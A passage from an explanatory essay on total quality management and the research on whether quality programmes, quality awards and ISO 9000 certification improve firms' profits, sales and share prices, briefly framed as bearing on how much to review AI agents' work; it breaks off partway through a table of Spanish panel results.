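# Total Quality Management and Firm Performance: The Evidence, and What It Says About Reviewing the Work of AI Agents

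## What total quality management promised, and how the promise can be tested

Total quality management (TQM) is a way of running an organisation in which everyone, from senior managers to production workers, is responsible for improving the processes that make the product or deliver the service. Its practices include finding out what customers want, measuring processes, involving employees in solving problems, and preventing defects. Japanese manufacturers developed much of it after the Second World War. American and European firms adopted it in the 1980s, when many of them were losing customers to Japanese competitors. Its advocates promised that a firm that prevented defects would have better products, lower costs and higher profits than a firm that made defects and then looked for them.

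Since the 1990s, economists and management researchers have tested that promise with company accounts, surveys and, more recently, experiments. Their findings now also matter to people who manage AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and running code. These managers also have to decide how much effort to put into checking finished work and how much into improving the process behind it.

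### The case against mass inspection

Mass inspection means checking all or most of the finished output to sort good from bad. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, a web guide to quality management, describes how companies made their products, sifted through them, repaired the defective ones where possible and scrapped any they couldn't fix.

The practice grew out of the way factories divided work. Link and Scott (2001), in *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige National Quality Program*, retell the history as the quality expert Joseph Juran wrote it. In the late nineteenth century, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had engineers plan the work and left supervisors and workers to carry it out. Craftsmanship suffered, and early in the twentieth century companies responded by creating central inspection departments. These departments sampled goods during production and examined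 finished goods in detail, and people came to see quality as their business. From the mid-1920s, probability theory gave inspectors a sound basis for judging a whole batch from a sample. But the division of labour survived, and Juran complained that in the 1940s and 1950s only the quality departments treated quality as a top priority.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, condensed his advice to managers into fourteen points. The third, as given in the Deming Institute's *Fourteen Points*, begins, "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Deming wanted firms to remove the need for mass inspection by "building quality into the product in the first place".

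Deming's main objection to relying on inspection was that it comes too late, when an item's quality is already fixed. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, reproduces the passage in which Deming credits the point to Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling methods: "You can not inspect quality into a product." The inspector can remove a bad item, but the firm has already paid for its material and labour, and the same process will keep producing more bad items. Curious Cat records Deming's own version as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". Deming also doubted that inspectors caught what they were supposed to catch. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, attributes such misses to human error and diluted responsibility, since no one is fully answerable for an item that several people inspect.

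Deming's advice still left room for inspection. Hunter considers inspection useful for collecting data that show whether something has gone wrong with the process and whether an attempted improvement worked. Deming accepted that firms might have to check every item where safety was at stake. He also made an exception for integrated circuits, because nobody knew how to build quality into that process, and Baudin observes that this was still true in 2012. Deming gave a break-even rule for when full inspection costs less. Some of his followers extend the exceptions. In *Software Code Reviews from a Deming Perspective*, Hunter defends code review, in which programmers read one another's code, because programming is difficult enough that errors slip through any process now available, and because a review can teach the team how to avoid the next bug. He adds that relying on review to catch bugs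 is "certainly not ideal", since reviewers miss things too.

Deming, then, opposed dependence on sorting. His case for improving the process instead was economic, and he opened *Out of the Crisis*, his best-known book, with it. Hunter sets out the steps in *Deming Chain Reaction*. Better quality means less rework, fewer mistakes and delays, and better use of machine time and materials, so costs fall. Productivity improves because the firm spends less effort doing things twice. The firm can then offer better quality at a lower price, win the market, stay in business and provide jobs. Lower costs are supposed to follow from a better process, and Hunter warns that a manager who starts by cutting costs from a spreadsheet will not get the rest of the chain.

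Each step in the chain could fail while the others hold. A firm might save on rework but spend the savings on training courses and consultants. It might cut its costs but not its prices, which would raise profit but not market share. If all its competitors made the same improvement at once, customers might get most of the benefit, and a comparison of profits across firms would show little difference even though every product had improved. Carrión-Garcia, Grisales and Papic (2017) point out in *Deming's chain reaction revisited* that the chain also assumes open, competitive markets, and they adapt it to other kinds of market. Researchers can therefore measure several outcomes (costs, sales, profits, share prices), and a null result on one of them does not refute the whole argument.

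### From Japan to the Baldrige Award and ISO 9000

From 1950 on, top managers in Japan took lessons based on the ideas behind the fourteen points, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. American managers took much longer to notice. The textbook chapter *Deming's 14 Points* dates the change to 1980, when NBC showed the documentary "If Japan Can … Why Can't We?", which explained why the Japanese credited Deming with much of their success. Deming said he was flooded with phone calls afterwards.

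The sudden interest was a response to real problems. Link and Scott report that American productivity fell in the early 1970s and again in the early to mid-1980s, and that firms in many critical industries lost world market share. Firms first responded piecemeal, with slogans for the workforce, statistical control of a single process, or improvement one project at a time. Juran judged the results of most of these efforts disappointing. By his account, senior managers came to see that they had to apply all the quality methods together, in every function and at every level of the company, and "total quality management" became the name for this. At first there was no agreement on what the term covered. An award and a certificate, both dating from 1987, gave firms a more definite goal, and researchers could count the firms that earned them.

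The award is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US Congress created to encourage American companies to improve quality and to present the winners as examples. Its criteria fall into seven categories, which in the 2001 version were leadership, strategic planning, customers and markets, information and analysis, human resources, process management, and business results. The Baldrige Performance Excellence Program's *The Metrology of Organizational Performance* (2015) explains how the volunteer examiners judge a firm. For a process, they consider whether the firm has a systematic and repeatable approach, uses it in all the relevant parts of the organisation, evaluates and improves it, and aligns it with its other processes and plans. For results, they look at current levels, trends (which generally need at least three data points) and comparisons with suitable other organisations.

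Link and Scott count only 43 awards up to 2000, although the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had sent out more than two million application forms by then. Many organisations wanted the criteria to audit themselves, and Juran thought that by the early 1990s the criteria had become the most widely accepted definition of TQM. A European Quality Award, with its own model for self-assessment, followed in 1992.

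ISO 9000 is a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for a firm's quality system, meaning the structure, procedures and resources it uses to make a consistent product. *Questions and Answers on Quality, the ISO 9000 Standard Series* (Breitenberg, 1992) describes the three models that a firm could originally choose from. ISO 9001 covered everything from design to servicing, ISO 9002 covered production and installation, and ISO 9003 covered only final inspection and testing. An outside auditor, or registrar, and not ISO itself, checks that the firm's system conforms to the standard, issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits.

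The certificate applies to the system and does not guarantee any product. Breitenberg also cautioned that registrars might interpret the standard differently. Even so, European standards bodies adopted the series as EN 29000, and Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) report in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* that more than 560,000 sites in 159 countries had adopted it by December 2001. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* now puts the number of organisations that have adopted it at over one million. The current edition, launched on 16 September 2026 (ISO, 2026), keeps the core framework of the 2015 edition and adds requirements on quality culture and ethical behaviour.

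The Baldrige Award and the ISO 9001 certificate measure different things, though people often treat them as two grades of the same thing. According to NIST's *Baldrige FAQs*, the Baldrige criteria concern competitiveness across the whole organisation, with heavy emphasis on business results, while ISO 9001 concerns conformity in operations that the organisation itself selects. ISO 9001 is mainly meant to give buyers a common basis for approving suppliers. A firm with mediocre profits can hold an ISO certificate for decades if it documents sound procedures and follows them. The same firm would struggle to win a Baldrige Award, because the examiners also score financial and market results. Researchers who find that winners earn more than other firms therefore have to ask how much of the difference already existed when the examiners chose them.

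### Why the promise is hard to test

A firm that adopts TQM usually changes several things at once. In the same few years it may retrain its workers, survey its customers, drop half its suppliers, redesign a production line and cut the number of inspectors. Deming's own list is just as varied. Besides the point on inspection, it includes advice to managers to stop choosing suppliers on price alone, drive out fear and abolish annual merit ratings. If the firm's profits then rise, its accounts don't show which change was responsible.

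Outsiders also cannot easily see how much a firm has changed. Corbett and colleagues call TQM "loosely defined" and describe what researchers have used in place of a direct measure of implementation depth, meaning how far daily work changes, as opposed to documents and slogans. Some researchers take a quality award as a sign that the programme is real, and others question managers at length. An ISO certificate has the advantage that a firm either holds one or does not, but some firms apply the principles seriously and others do the minimum to pass the audit, so an average over all certified firms includes both. Certificates also usually belong to sites, while profits are recorded for whole companies. If one plant out of twenty has a certificate, its effect has to be large before it shows up in the company's accounts.

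The most serious difficulty is the selection effect, a difference that arises because better firms choose the programme, or are chosen for it, and not because the programme works. Corbett and colleagues cite a study of the Basque region in which Heras and colleagues found that more profitable firms were more likely to seek ISO 9000 certification. Their own American data show a similar pattern in return on assets (ROA), the usual measure of performance, calculated as operating income divided by total assets. Two years before certification, the firms in their sample had an average ROA of 15.7 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for uncertified firms of similar size in the same industries. Certification is unlikely to have caused a lead that the firms already had two years earlier.

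An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose some firms in an industry adopt TQM, and a researcher has the average ROA of several groups of firms just before adoption and three years later.

| Group | ROA before | ROA three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted TQM | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| All other firms in the industry | 8% | 9% | +1 point |
| Only those other firms that also began at 12% | 12% | 13.5% | +1.5 points |

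A researcher who looks only at the later figures sees 14 per cent against 9 and reports an advantage of five points. Four of those points were there before the programme began. The method called difference-in-differences removes them by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in adopters) − (change in non-adopters) = 2 − 1 = 1 point.

This calculation assumes that without TQM the adopters would have improved by the same one point as everybody else. But strong firms may have been pulling away from weak ones anyway. The last row of the table therefore compares the adopters with matched controls, which are firms that started out equally profitable but did not adopt TQM. The controls gained 1.5 points, which leaves half a point for the programme. The estimate has dropped from five points to half a point, even though every figure in the table is accurate.

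An event study applies this logic to firms that act in different years. The researcher treats the date of each firm's award or certificate as year zero, whether it fell in 1991 or 1996, and follows the firm and its controls for several years on either side. A firm rewrites its procedures before the auditor arrives, so some of the benefit may come early. Corbett and colleagues therefore matched firms on their position two years before certification. Because a result that appears under only one way of picking controls deserves little trust, they also repeated the analysis with controls that resembled the certified firms in size, ROA or both. How large the estimated effect was and when it appeared varied with the choice of controls.

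Even careful matching accounts only for differences the researcher can observe. Suppose a new chief executive replaces worn-out machinery and introduces TQM in the same year. If the control firm has the same size and past profits but no new chief executive, the researcher will credit TQM with whatever the machinery achieved. Surveys have this weakness too, and their answers may also be biased because the managers who report the benefits are often the people who decided to pay for the programme. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets help with new practices, avoid both problems as long as someone measures the results independently, but such trials are rare and recent.

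### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Even if a well-designed study overcame all these obstacles and established that TQM raised profits, it would not establish that relying less on inspection helped, because firms can adopt most of TQM and still inspect as much as before.

Many firms that adopted quality management kept inspecting their products. According to Breitenberg's comparison, all three of the original ISO 9000 models required inspection and testing, and a firm could earn an ISO 9003 certificate for final inspection and testing alone. In the optical fibre industry, which American companies dominated in the early 1990s, a survey cited by Link and Scott found that the successful American firms built quality in through design and process control and still tested the finished product. Baudin writes that even the best car makers test every engine before assembly. In his account, the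 car and aerospace companies that took up Deming's third point in the 1980s kept their inspections but changed their main purpose from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

Anyone considering dropping the review of an AI agent's code needs the claim about inspection to be true, but higher profits at TQM firms are weak evidence for it. A direct test would compare firms or production lines that inspect different amounts but have otherwise similar quality programmes. The best-known TQM studies use company accounts, which do not record how much a firm inspects.

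## Firms that won quality awards: profits, sales and share prices

The best-known evidence that TQM pays comes from two American professors of management, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, who in 1991 began comparing award winners with other firms. According to the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, Singhal had read in the *Wall Street Journal* about a company whose shares rose on the day it won a prestigious quality award, even though the Dow Jones index fell heavily. He and Hendricks wanted to know whether the company's quality programme had contributed to the rise, and whether such programmes improved a firm's performance over many years.

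### Six hundred winners and their controls

Hendricks and Singhal treated a quality award as a sign that a firm had put TQM into practice effectively. They studied nearly 600 winners, all listed companies with published accounts and about three quarters of them manufacturers. About 140 organisations had given the awards. Some were independent bodies, such as NIST and state award programmes, and others were large customers, such as the Detroit car makers, that gave awards to their own suppliers. Hendricks and Singhal compared the winners with firms of similar size that faced similar economic and competitive conditions in their industries.

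They counted time from each firm's first award. The "implementation period" ran from six years before the award to one year before it, when the firm was presumably introducing TQM. The "post-implementation period" ran from one year before the award to four years after it. It began before the award because a firm needs a working programme to win one.

During the implementation period, winners and controls performed about equally well. Singhal called this good news, because he had expected the costs of training and reorganisation to depress profits. In the following five years the two groups diverged, as Quality Digest reports:

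| Average change, one year before the award to four years after | Winners | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | +91% | +43% |
| Sales | +69% | +32% |
| Total assets | +79% | +37% |
| Employees | +23% | +7% |

*TQM, Six Sigma & Lean; Do The Shareholders Benefit?*, a summary of the same research by the consultancy Strategos, puts the chance of so large a gap in operating income arising by luck at about 0.5 per cent.

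Smaller winners gained more than larger ones. Hendricks and Singhal split the sample at its median of $600 million in total assets. Operating income grew 63 percentage points more in the smaller firms than in their controls, and 22 points more in the larger firms than in theirs. They argued that small firms gain more because they already have some of the teamwork that TQM requires and less bureaucracy to obstruct it. The gains of a single award-winning division may also be hard to see in a large parent company's accounts.

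The type of award made a similar difference. Winners of independent awards beat their controls by 73 points on operating income, against 33 points for winners of customer awards. Hendricks and Singhal took this as a sign that the independent award winners had more mature programmes, since independent examiners apply stricter and broader criteria. But Baldrige examiners also score business results, so they may have picked firms that were already succeeding.

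Two other comparisons in the Strategos summary fit the theory better. Winners that relied less on expensive plant and equipment beat their controls by 65 points, while capital-intensive winners beat theirs by 21, as one would expect if the gains came from employees' ideas and effort. Focused firms did better than diversified ones (56 points against 30), perhaps because a lesson learned in one unit is easier to use in another that does similar work.

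*Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997), the professors' academic paper on operating performance, covers a longer period, from six years before the first award to three years after. Club Excelencia en Gestión, a Spanish management association, says the sample included 463 winners. On average, operating income grew by 107 percentage points more in winners than in controls, but the median difference was 48 points. For sales, the average difference was 64 points and the median 24. A minority of very successful firms pulled the averages up, so the medians, which are still large, are a better guide to what a typical winner gained.

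### Growth more than margin

If better quality lowers costs, as Deming argued, a firm should earn more on each sale. The growth figures give a rough idea of how much of the winners' extra profit came from wider margins, since operating income equals sales multiplied by the margin on each dollar of sales. By the end of the period, operating income had grown by a factor of 1.91 for winners and 1.43 for controls, a ratio of 1.34. Sales had grown by factors of 1.69 and 1.32, a ratio of 1.28. Wider margins therefore account for a factor of only about 1.04 (1.34 ÷ 1.28).

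Winners' income also grew only slightly faster than their assets. Income rose by 91 per cent and assets by 79 per cent, so income per dollar of assets rose by about 7 per cent (1.91 ÷ 1.79), compared with about 4 per cent for controls.

These calculations are rough because they use a ratio of two averages, which a few fast-growing companies can dominate even if they hardly affect the average of the firms' own ratios. Strategos also reports changes in the ratios themselves. Return on sales improved by 8 per cent among winners and not at all among controls, while return on assets improved by 9 per cent among winners and 6 per cent among controls. If these are proportional changes, as they appear to be, a winner that had kept 10 cents of each dollar of sales would now keep 10.8 cents. That gain is worth having, but it explains only a small part of the 48-point gap in income growth.

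The profit measure also favours firms that expand. Hendricks and Singhal used operating income before depreciation, which leaves out the yearly cost of wear on buildings and machines. According to the 1997 paper, winners had increased their capital spending more than controls in the years before their awards. A firm that buys a second production line and sells the output will report higher income on this measure even if the line barely covers its cost. The paper found only "weak evidence" that winners did better on costs.

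The studies offer much stronger evidence that award winners grow than that preventing defects makes production cheaper, and the case against mass inspection depends mostly on the second claim. These results don't count against quality management itself, since customers who like a product buy more of it, and extra sales are also part of Deming's chain.

### What investors gained

Growth can hurt shareholders if a firm pays too much for it, for instance by issuing new shares to buy other companies, so share prices provide a separate test. In *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (2001), Hendricks and Singhal compared winners' shares with those of several matched control groups. They found no difference over the five years of implementation. Over the next five years, the winners' shares outperformed by 38 to 46 per cent on average, depending on the control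 group.

Their earlier report for managers compared winners with a simpler benchmark, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Winners' shares rose by 114 per cent in the post-implementation period, while an equal investment in the index would have earned 80 per cent. Quality Digest puts the difference at an average of $669 million in market value per winner. Most of it came in the later years. According to Strategos, winners beat the index by 5 per cent in the third year, 7 per cent in the fourth and 12 per cent in the fifth.

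Investors seem to have expected little of this when the awards were announced. Hendricks and Singhal (1996), in *Quality Awards and the Market Value of the Firm*, measured "abnormal" returns on the day of the announcement, meaning the change in a share's price beyond what the market's movement would predict. The average was between 0.59 and 0.67 per cent. It was higher for smaller firms (1.16 to 1.26 per cent) and for independent awards (1.31 to 1.65 per cent). Hendricks and Singhal regarded these figures as a lower bound on the value of the quality programme, since investors may already have known about it and priced in some of the benefit. They also found that winners' shares became less sensitive to market swings, which makes them less risky to hold.

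Adams, McQueen and Seawright (1999), in *Revisiting the Stock Price Impact of Quality Awards*, repeated the test with Baldrige and state award winners and found only weak evidence of even a small reaction on the day. The Baldrige effect was only marginally significant, and it came from four companies. State awards had no significant effect, and neither did awards of any kind between 1992 and 1997. Half of the winners had a positive abnormal return, as would be expected by chance. Adams and colleagues thought that TQM could still reward shareholders, but long before or after the award.

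A rise of 0.6 per cent on the day is hard to reconcile with outperformance of around 40 per cent over five years. If awards reliably predicted gains of that size, investors who knew this would have bid the price up at once. Investors may not have understood what an award meant, or much of the later gain may have had causes that nobody could have foreseen from the award. The five years also begin a year before the prize, so the two periods only partly overlap. In a Gresham College lecture, *Does investing in excellence pay?*, Bendell (2007) remarked that anyone who wanted to profit from the pattern would have to buy the shares a year before the company won.

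### The same method in Europe

Tony Bendell was describing a European version of the study, which he and his team at the University of Leicester carried out with Singhal's help. They looked for firms that had won awards based on the European model of "excellence", a successor to TQM that puts more weight on results. They matched each winner with a control company incorporated in the same country, in the same broad industry group, and as close as possible in total assets (never more than three times larger or smaller). After discarding firms with missing accounts, or with mergers that made comparison impossible, they had 120 winners, 85 of which had their head offices in Europe.

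One year after the award, the winners led by 3 per cent on share value and 8 per cent on sales, measured from the year before the award. After three years they led by 36 per cent on share value, 17 per cent on sales and 20 per cent on assets. After five years they led by 77 per cent on sales and 44 per cent on assets. Total costs as a share of sales had fallen by only 1.5 per cent more in winners after one year, and Bendell concluded that the benefit came mainly from higher sales rather than lower costs. The European winners, like the American ones, therefore stood out mainly for their growth.

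*Total quality beyond North America* (Boulter, Bendell and Dahlgaard, 2013) later gave the full analysis and reported that the American result held in Europe despite the different company structures and institutions. That makes it less likely that Hendricks and Singhal had found something peculiar to American firms in one decade. But the replication used the same method, so it has the same weaknesses. The European industry groups were very broad, so a winner's control firm might be in quite a different business. Some winners lacked data for the full period, and the rise in the sales gap from 17 to 77 per cent within two years may partly reflect which firms remained in the sample. The European Foundation for Quality Management, whose model the awards used, commissioned the work with its British partner.

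Studies of single countries have been less encouraging. *Quality awards and performance* examined Spanish firms that won prizes between 1997 and 2003, and found higher profitability only among the pioneers. Early adopters may have gained an advantage that disappeared once their competitors caught up. In Japan, whose Deming Prize was the model for later awards, *Can winners be losers?* found that for the vast majority of large manufacturers, winning was followed by worse performance. Its explanation is that firms competing for a prize may strain their resources or concentrate too narrowly on winning.

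### Were the winners better firms all along?

York and Miree (2004) tested for the selection problem in *Causation or Covariation*. They found that award winners did better financially than their peers after the award, but had also done better before it.

An existing lead distorts any comparison of a single year's profits. This is less of a problem for Hendricks and Singhal's results, because they compared changes, and a constant lead cancels out. They also found no significant difference during the implementation years, so the winners were not simply pulling ahead the whole time. Something around the time of the award seems to have made the winners grow faster.

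TQM may explain the winners' growth, but their capital spending before the awards suggests another explanation. Firms build new plant when they expect demand to rise. If it does, their sales, assets and staff increase, as the winners' did, whether or not they have a quality programme. A control firm of the same size in the same industry may not have had the same prospects.

The post-implementation period starts a year before the award, so it includes results that the examiners could already see. A firm with an excellent year was more likely to win, and so to enter the sample, and that same year then counted as a benefit of TQM. The yearly share-price figures partly address this concern. Most of the outperformance came from the third year of the period onwards, which began about a year after the award, so the examiners could not have taken it into account.

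Some errors would instead make the studies understate the effect of TQM. As Bendell points out, a control firm that has never won an award may still practise TQM. If many controls did, the studies compared TQM firms with a mixture of TQM and non-TQM firms.

### The programmes that never won anything

A firm whose quality programme collapses after two years does not win an award, so every study described so far leaves it out or may even count it among the controls. Suppose, for example, that 100 firms adopt TQM. In 20 of them it raises profits by 10 per cent and leads to an award. In the other 80 it achieves nothing and costs 1 per cent of profits. A study of award winners would report a gain of 10 per cent, but the average over all adopters would be (20 × 10 − 80 × 1) ÷ 100, or 1.2 per cent.

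Hendricks and Singhal set out to measure *effective* TQM and said so in their papers' titles. They told Quality Digest that most firms claim to have implemented TQM but few have done so effectively. They estimated what TQM is worth to a firm that makes it work. A manager deciding whether to start a programme also needs to know the chance of success, which can't be estimated from a sample of winners. Easton and Jarrell dealt with this problem by selecting firms that had adopted TQM, whether or not they had won an award.

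Critics of the awards liked to cite winners that failed, most often the Wallace Company, a family-owned distributor of pipes and valves in Houston. Its chief executive, John Wallace, attended the Baldrige ceremony on 13 December 1990, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990). The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in late January 1992. In the Los Angeles Times' *Going for Broke*, Gail Cooper, a turnaround consultant who had joined the company, said it was losing $300,000 a month while its officials led tours of the firm and lectured about the award.

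Cooper's account better explains why the managers were slow to deal with the losses than why the losses occurred, and it is the view of one person who was trying to rescue the company. Christopher Hart, a consultant who recommends the Baldrige method to his clients, discussed the case in the Chief Executive article *What's Wrong-And Right-With The Baldrige Awards*. He conceded that the first edition of the criteria put little emphasis on financial indicators, and noted that later editions required more financial data. He also argued that no examiner can predict a downturn in a company's markets.

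Wallace shows that a firm could satisfy the 1990 examiners and still be close to insolvency. It does not contradict the averages that Hendricks and Singhal found, because hundreds of winners can have a large average gain even if one fails. Wallace also could not have been in their sample, which was limited to listed companies. If private firms are more likely to fail after winning, the published averages are too favourable, but a single case cannot establish that. If, as Hart conceded, the early examiners largely ignored finances, they can't have chosen winners mainly for their profits, so the selection effect that sceptics point to should have been weaker in those years.

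Wisner and Eakins (1994), in *A Performance Assessment of the US Baldrige Quality Award Winners*, looked at all 17 companies that had won the award by then. They found substantial improvements in operations, but these did not always lead to financial success. They advised managers to treat quality programmes as a foundation for competing, not as a cure for a firm's economic troubles.

### The Baldrige Index

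While academics argued over control groups, NIST was promoting a much simpler comparison between award winners and the S&P 500. Between February 1995 and April 2004 it published ten studies, listed in its *Stock Studies* (2001), of an imaginary share portfolio that became known as the "Baldrige Index". In the first study, NIST invested an imaginary $1,000 in each publicly traded company that had won a Baldrige Award, at the beginning of April in the year of the award. By October 1994 the winners had returned 92 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the S&P 500. NIST reported that when the winners came out ahead for the third time, in February 1997, the director of the award programme told the press that the study demonstrated that a quality approach "can be financially profitable".

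NIST did not compare the portfolio with matched controls or adjust its returns for risk. It also set the share purchases months before anyone outside the award programme knew who had won, although it later moved them to the month after the announcement.

In *A Baldrige Portfolio*, Helmuth and Lee tried to reproduce the result. They found that winners had returned 99 per cent up to October 1994, compared with 57 per cent for the S&P 500. Because some winners were listed on the NASDAQ, they then compared the winners with that index, which contains more technology companies. It had returned 95 per cent, so the winners' advantage almost vanished. When they extended the comparison to July 1998 and added later winners, the winners trailed both indexes, returning 209 per cent against 350 per cent for the S&P 500 and 424 per cent for the NASDAQ.

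The reversal rests on a faulty benchmark. Helmuth and Lee describe the index figure as an average over the same holding periods as the winners' shares. But only Motorola and Westinghouse entered the portfolio in April 1988, and eleven of its eighteen shares entered in 1992 or later. The annual changes listed in *S&P 500 Index Forecast* (2012), together with monthly figures from StatMuse and its *stock market chart by month 1998 to 2001*, imply that the S&P 500 rose by about 340 per cent from the start of April 1988 to the end of June 1998. An average over mostly shorter periods cannot exceed the rise over the whole decade, so the 350 per cent figure must cover close to the entire ten years.

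Measuring the index from roughly the date of each purchase gives an average return of about 185 per cent. NIST's own matched comparisons are consistent with this. NIST's *'Baldrige Index' Outperforms S&P 500 For Fourth Year* gives an S&P 500 return of 148 per cent up to December 1997, and IndustryWeek's *Baldrige Winners Show Bottom-Line Results, Too* (2005) gives 173 per cent up to December 1998. The earlier comparison has the same fault. The matched return for 1994 is about 31 per cent, close to NIST's 33 and well below Helmuth and Lee's 57. They treated both indices alike, so their NASDAQ figures are probably too high as well.

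Even with the benchmark corrected, the returns do not support NIST's claim, because so much of the gain came from one company. Solectron, an electronics manufacturer that won in 1991 and again in 1997, returned 527 per cent by October 1994 and 2,002 per cent by July 1998. The following table uses the returns that Helmuth and Lee list for each share, which average 92 per cent for 1994 and 228 per cent for 1998. They report 99 per cent for 1994, because they left one winner, Zytec, out of the average, and 209 per cent for 1998.

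| Period ending | Winners, average return | Winners without Solectron | S&P 500 in Helmuth and Lee | S&P 500 over matched periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | 92% | 52% | 57% | about 31% |
| July 1998 | 228% | 124% | 350% | about 185% |

The winners beat the matched index in both 1994 and 1998. Without Solectron, they were still ahead in 1994, mainly because of Motorola (the other ten averaged 20 per cent), but well behind in 1998.

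NIST's later method made the portfolio even more dependent on a few companies. NIST still invested $1,000 in each winner that was a whole company, but if the winner was a division, it invested only a fraction of $1,000, equal to the division's share of the parent's employees. This was a reasonable way to avoid giving one IBM factory in Minnesota credit for the whole company's share price, but it put most of the money in a handful of whole companies. In NIST's *Baldrige Stock Study 2001* (2001), investments of $7,282 grew to $57,185 by December 2000, a return of 685 per cent, compared with 163 per cent for the S&P 500. The $1,000 invested in Solectron in 1991 grew to $32,850, and the investment in Zytec, another electronics firm, grew to $12,151. Without those two purchases, the return falls to 131 per cent, compared with about 150 per cent for the index over the same dates as the remaining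 investments.

The same study contains a better comparison group, though NIST did not use it as one. NIST also tracked a portfolio of all the listed applicants that had done well enough to receive a visit from the examiners, including the eventual winners. Removing the winners' investments from that portfolio leaves the firms that were visited but did not win. These firms also had serious quality programmes, but their shares returned about 159 per cent, only slightly more than the S&P 500's 149 per cent over the same dates.

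The Baldrige Index peaked in the February 2000 study, when NIST reported a return of 1,101 per cent for whole-company winners against 228 per cent for the S&P 500. Technology shares then collapsed. In NIST's *Baldrige Index Beaten by S&P 500 After Nine Winning Years* (2003), only two whole companies remained in the portfolio, Solectron and Eastman Chemical. They had lost 34 per cent, while the S&P 500 had gained 48 per cent. A year earlier the same two companies had been beating the S&P 500 by about 4.5 to 1. Their quality management is unlikely to have changed enough in twelve months to explain the reversal. NIST discontinued the studies in 2004 because, according to its *Baldrige Stock Studies*, most new winners were business units, private companies or non-profit organisations, which have no share price of their own.

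Helmuth and Lee also ran a more careful test, which gets less attention than their index comparison. They paired 19 winners with firms in the same industry that were similar in size or in the ratio of market value to book value. In the year before the award, the winners did better than their controls under every matching method. In the year after it, the median winner did slightly worse. Over three years, with only 12 winners left, the winners led by an average of 42 to 45 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Helmuth and Lee attributed them to a few outliers.

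The three-year averages are nonetheless about as large as the 38 to 46 per cent that Hendricks and Singhal found over five years with a far bigger sample. A dozen companies with such scattered returns are too few to confirm or rule out an effect of that size. Jacob, Madu and Tang (2012), in *Financial performance of Baldrige Award winners*, reviewed two decades of such work and called the conclusion "somewhat mixed". That is fair for Baldrige winners alone, since too few of them are listed to settle the matter. The case that award winners outperform depends on the hundreds of firms with lesser-known prizes, and the reasons for their well-documented growth remain unclear.

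## Firms that adopted TQM: interviews, panels and surveys

A firm can practise TQM for years without competing for a prize. To include such firms, researchers need another way to find out who practises TQM and how thoroughly. A few have interviewed managers and then followed the firms' published accounts. Far more have used questionnaires, often asking one manager in each firm about both the programme and its results. Questionnaires are cheap and can show which parts of TQM are associated with good performance, but the findings depend on the judgement of the managers who answer.

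### 108 firms that started between 1981 and 1991

Easton and Jarrell (1998), in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, studied 108 firms that began TQM between 1981 and 1991. They counted time from the launch of each firm's programme, whereas Hendricks and Singhal had counted from the firm's first award. Easton and Jarrell's sample could therefore include firms whose programmes had not got very far.

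The researchers counted a firm as practising TQM if its management system substantially addressed the Baldrige criteria. Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?* lists the nine features they looked for. A TQM firm manages its work as a set of processes, improves those processes systematically, and does so throughout the company, including in product development and support departments. It lets customers define quality, bases decisions on data, involves employees through teams and training, and runs improvement projects across departments. It also works on quality with its suppliers, and its managers at all levels treat TQM as critical to competing. Preventing defects is only part of one feature, and the amount of inspection is not among the nine.

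Easton and Jarrell used interviews to judge how advanced each firm's TQM system was. They then estimated how each firm would have performed without TQM and compared this with its actual income, sales and inventories over five years, adjusted for firm size. They made a similar comparison for share returns.

The adopters beat their benchmarks on both accounting measures and share returns. Firms with more advanced TQM systems improved more, and manufacturers improved more than service companies.

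Layoffs could have produced the same pattern. If a firm dismisses a tenth of its staff and its income stays the same, income per employee rises by 11 per cent even though quality has not changed. Easton and Jarrell tested this explanation and concluded that downsizing did not account for the improvement.

The larger gains at the advanced firms would be expected if TQM caused them. But well-run firms probably carry their programmes further, and they might have prospered without TQM. Hindsight could add to the pattern, since managers of thriving companies may describe their quality systems to interviewers more favourably than managers of companies in trouble.

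The sample also leaves out the shallowest programmes, since a company that only bought a training course and put up some posters would not have met the definition. The study is still more useful than the award studies to a manager deciding whether to start, because it includes less advanced adopters and finds that they gained less.

### The Spanish panel

Corredor and Goñi (2010), in *TQM and Performance*, also studied award winners, but used a stricter statistical method. They wanted to know whether TQM firms in general improve, whether they were already ahead, and whether pioneers gain more than the firms that follow them. Their 80 winners had received Spanish prizes based on the European excellence model between 1997 and 2003. *Quality awards and performance* covers the same prize years, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Each winner was compared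 with nine firms of similar size in the same industry, 720 in all, using accounts from 1994 to 2006.

A panel follows the same firms over many years, so each firm can serve as its own comparison. In simplified form, Corredor and Goñi's model was:

performance this year = a + b × performance last year + c × size + d × award term + firm effect + year effect + error

The firm effect represents everything about a firm that stays the same, such as a good location or a capable family of owners. Looking at year-to-year changes removes it. The year effect accounts for booms and recessions that affect every firm. *d* is then the extra performance associated with the award. Corredor and Goñi estimated *d* separately for the year before the award, the year of the award and the year after, using seven measures that included ROA, return on sales, cash flow and value added per employee.

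For the whole sample, none of the 21 estimates was significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. They then split the winners by date:

| Average ROA | Year before award | Year after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early winners (1997–2000) | 6.67% | 6.66% | 5.15% |
| Their controls | 5.40% | 4.38% | 2.85% |
| Late winners (2001–2003) | 6.24% | 4.37% | 4.26% |
| Their controls | 4.65% | 3.09% | 4.82% |

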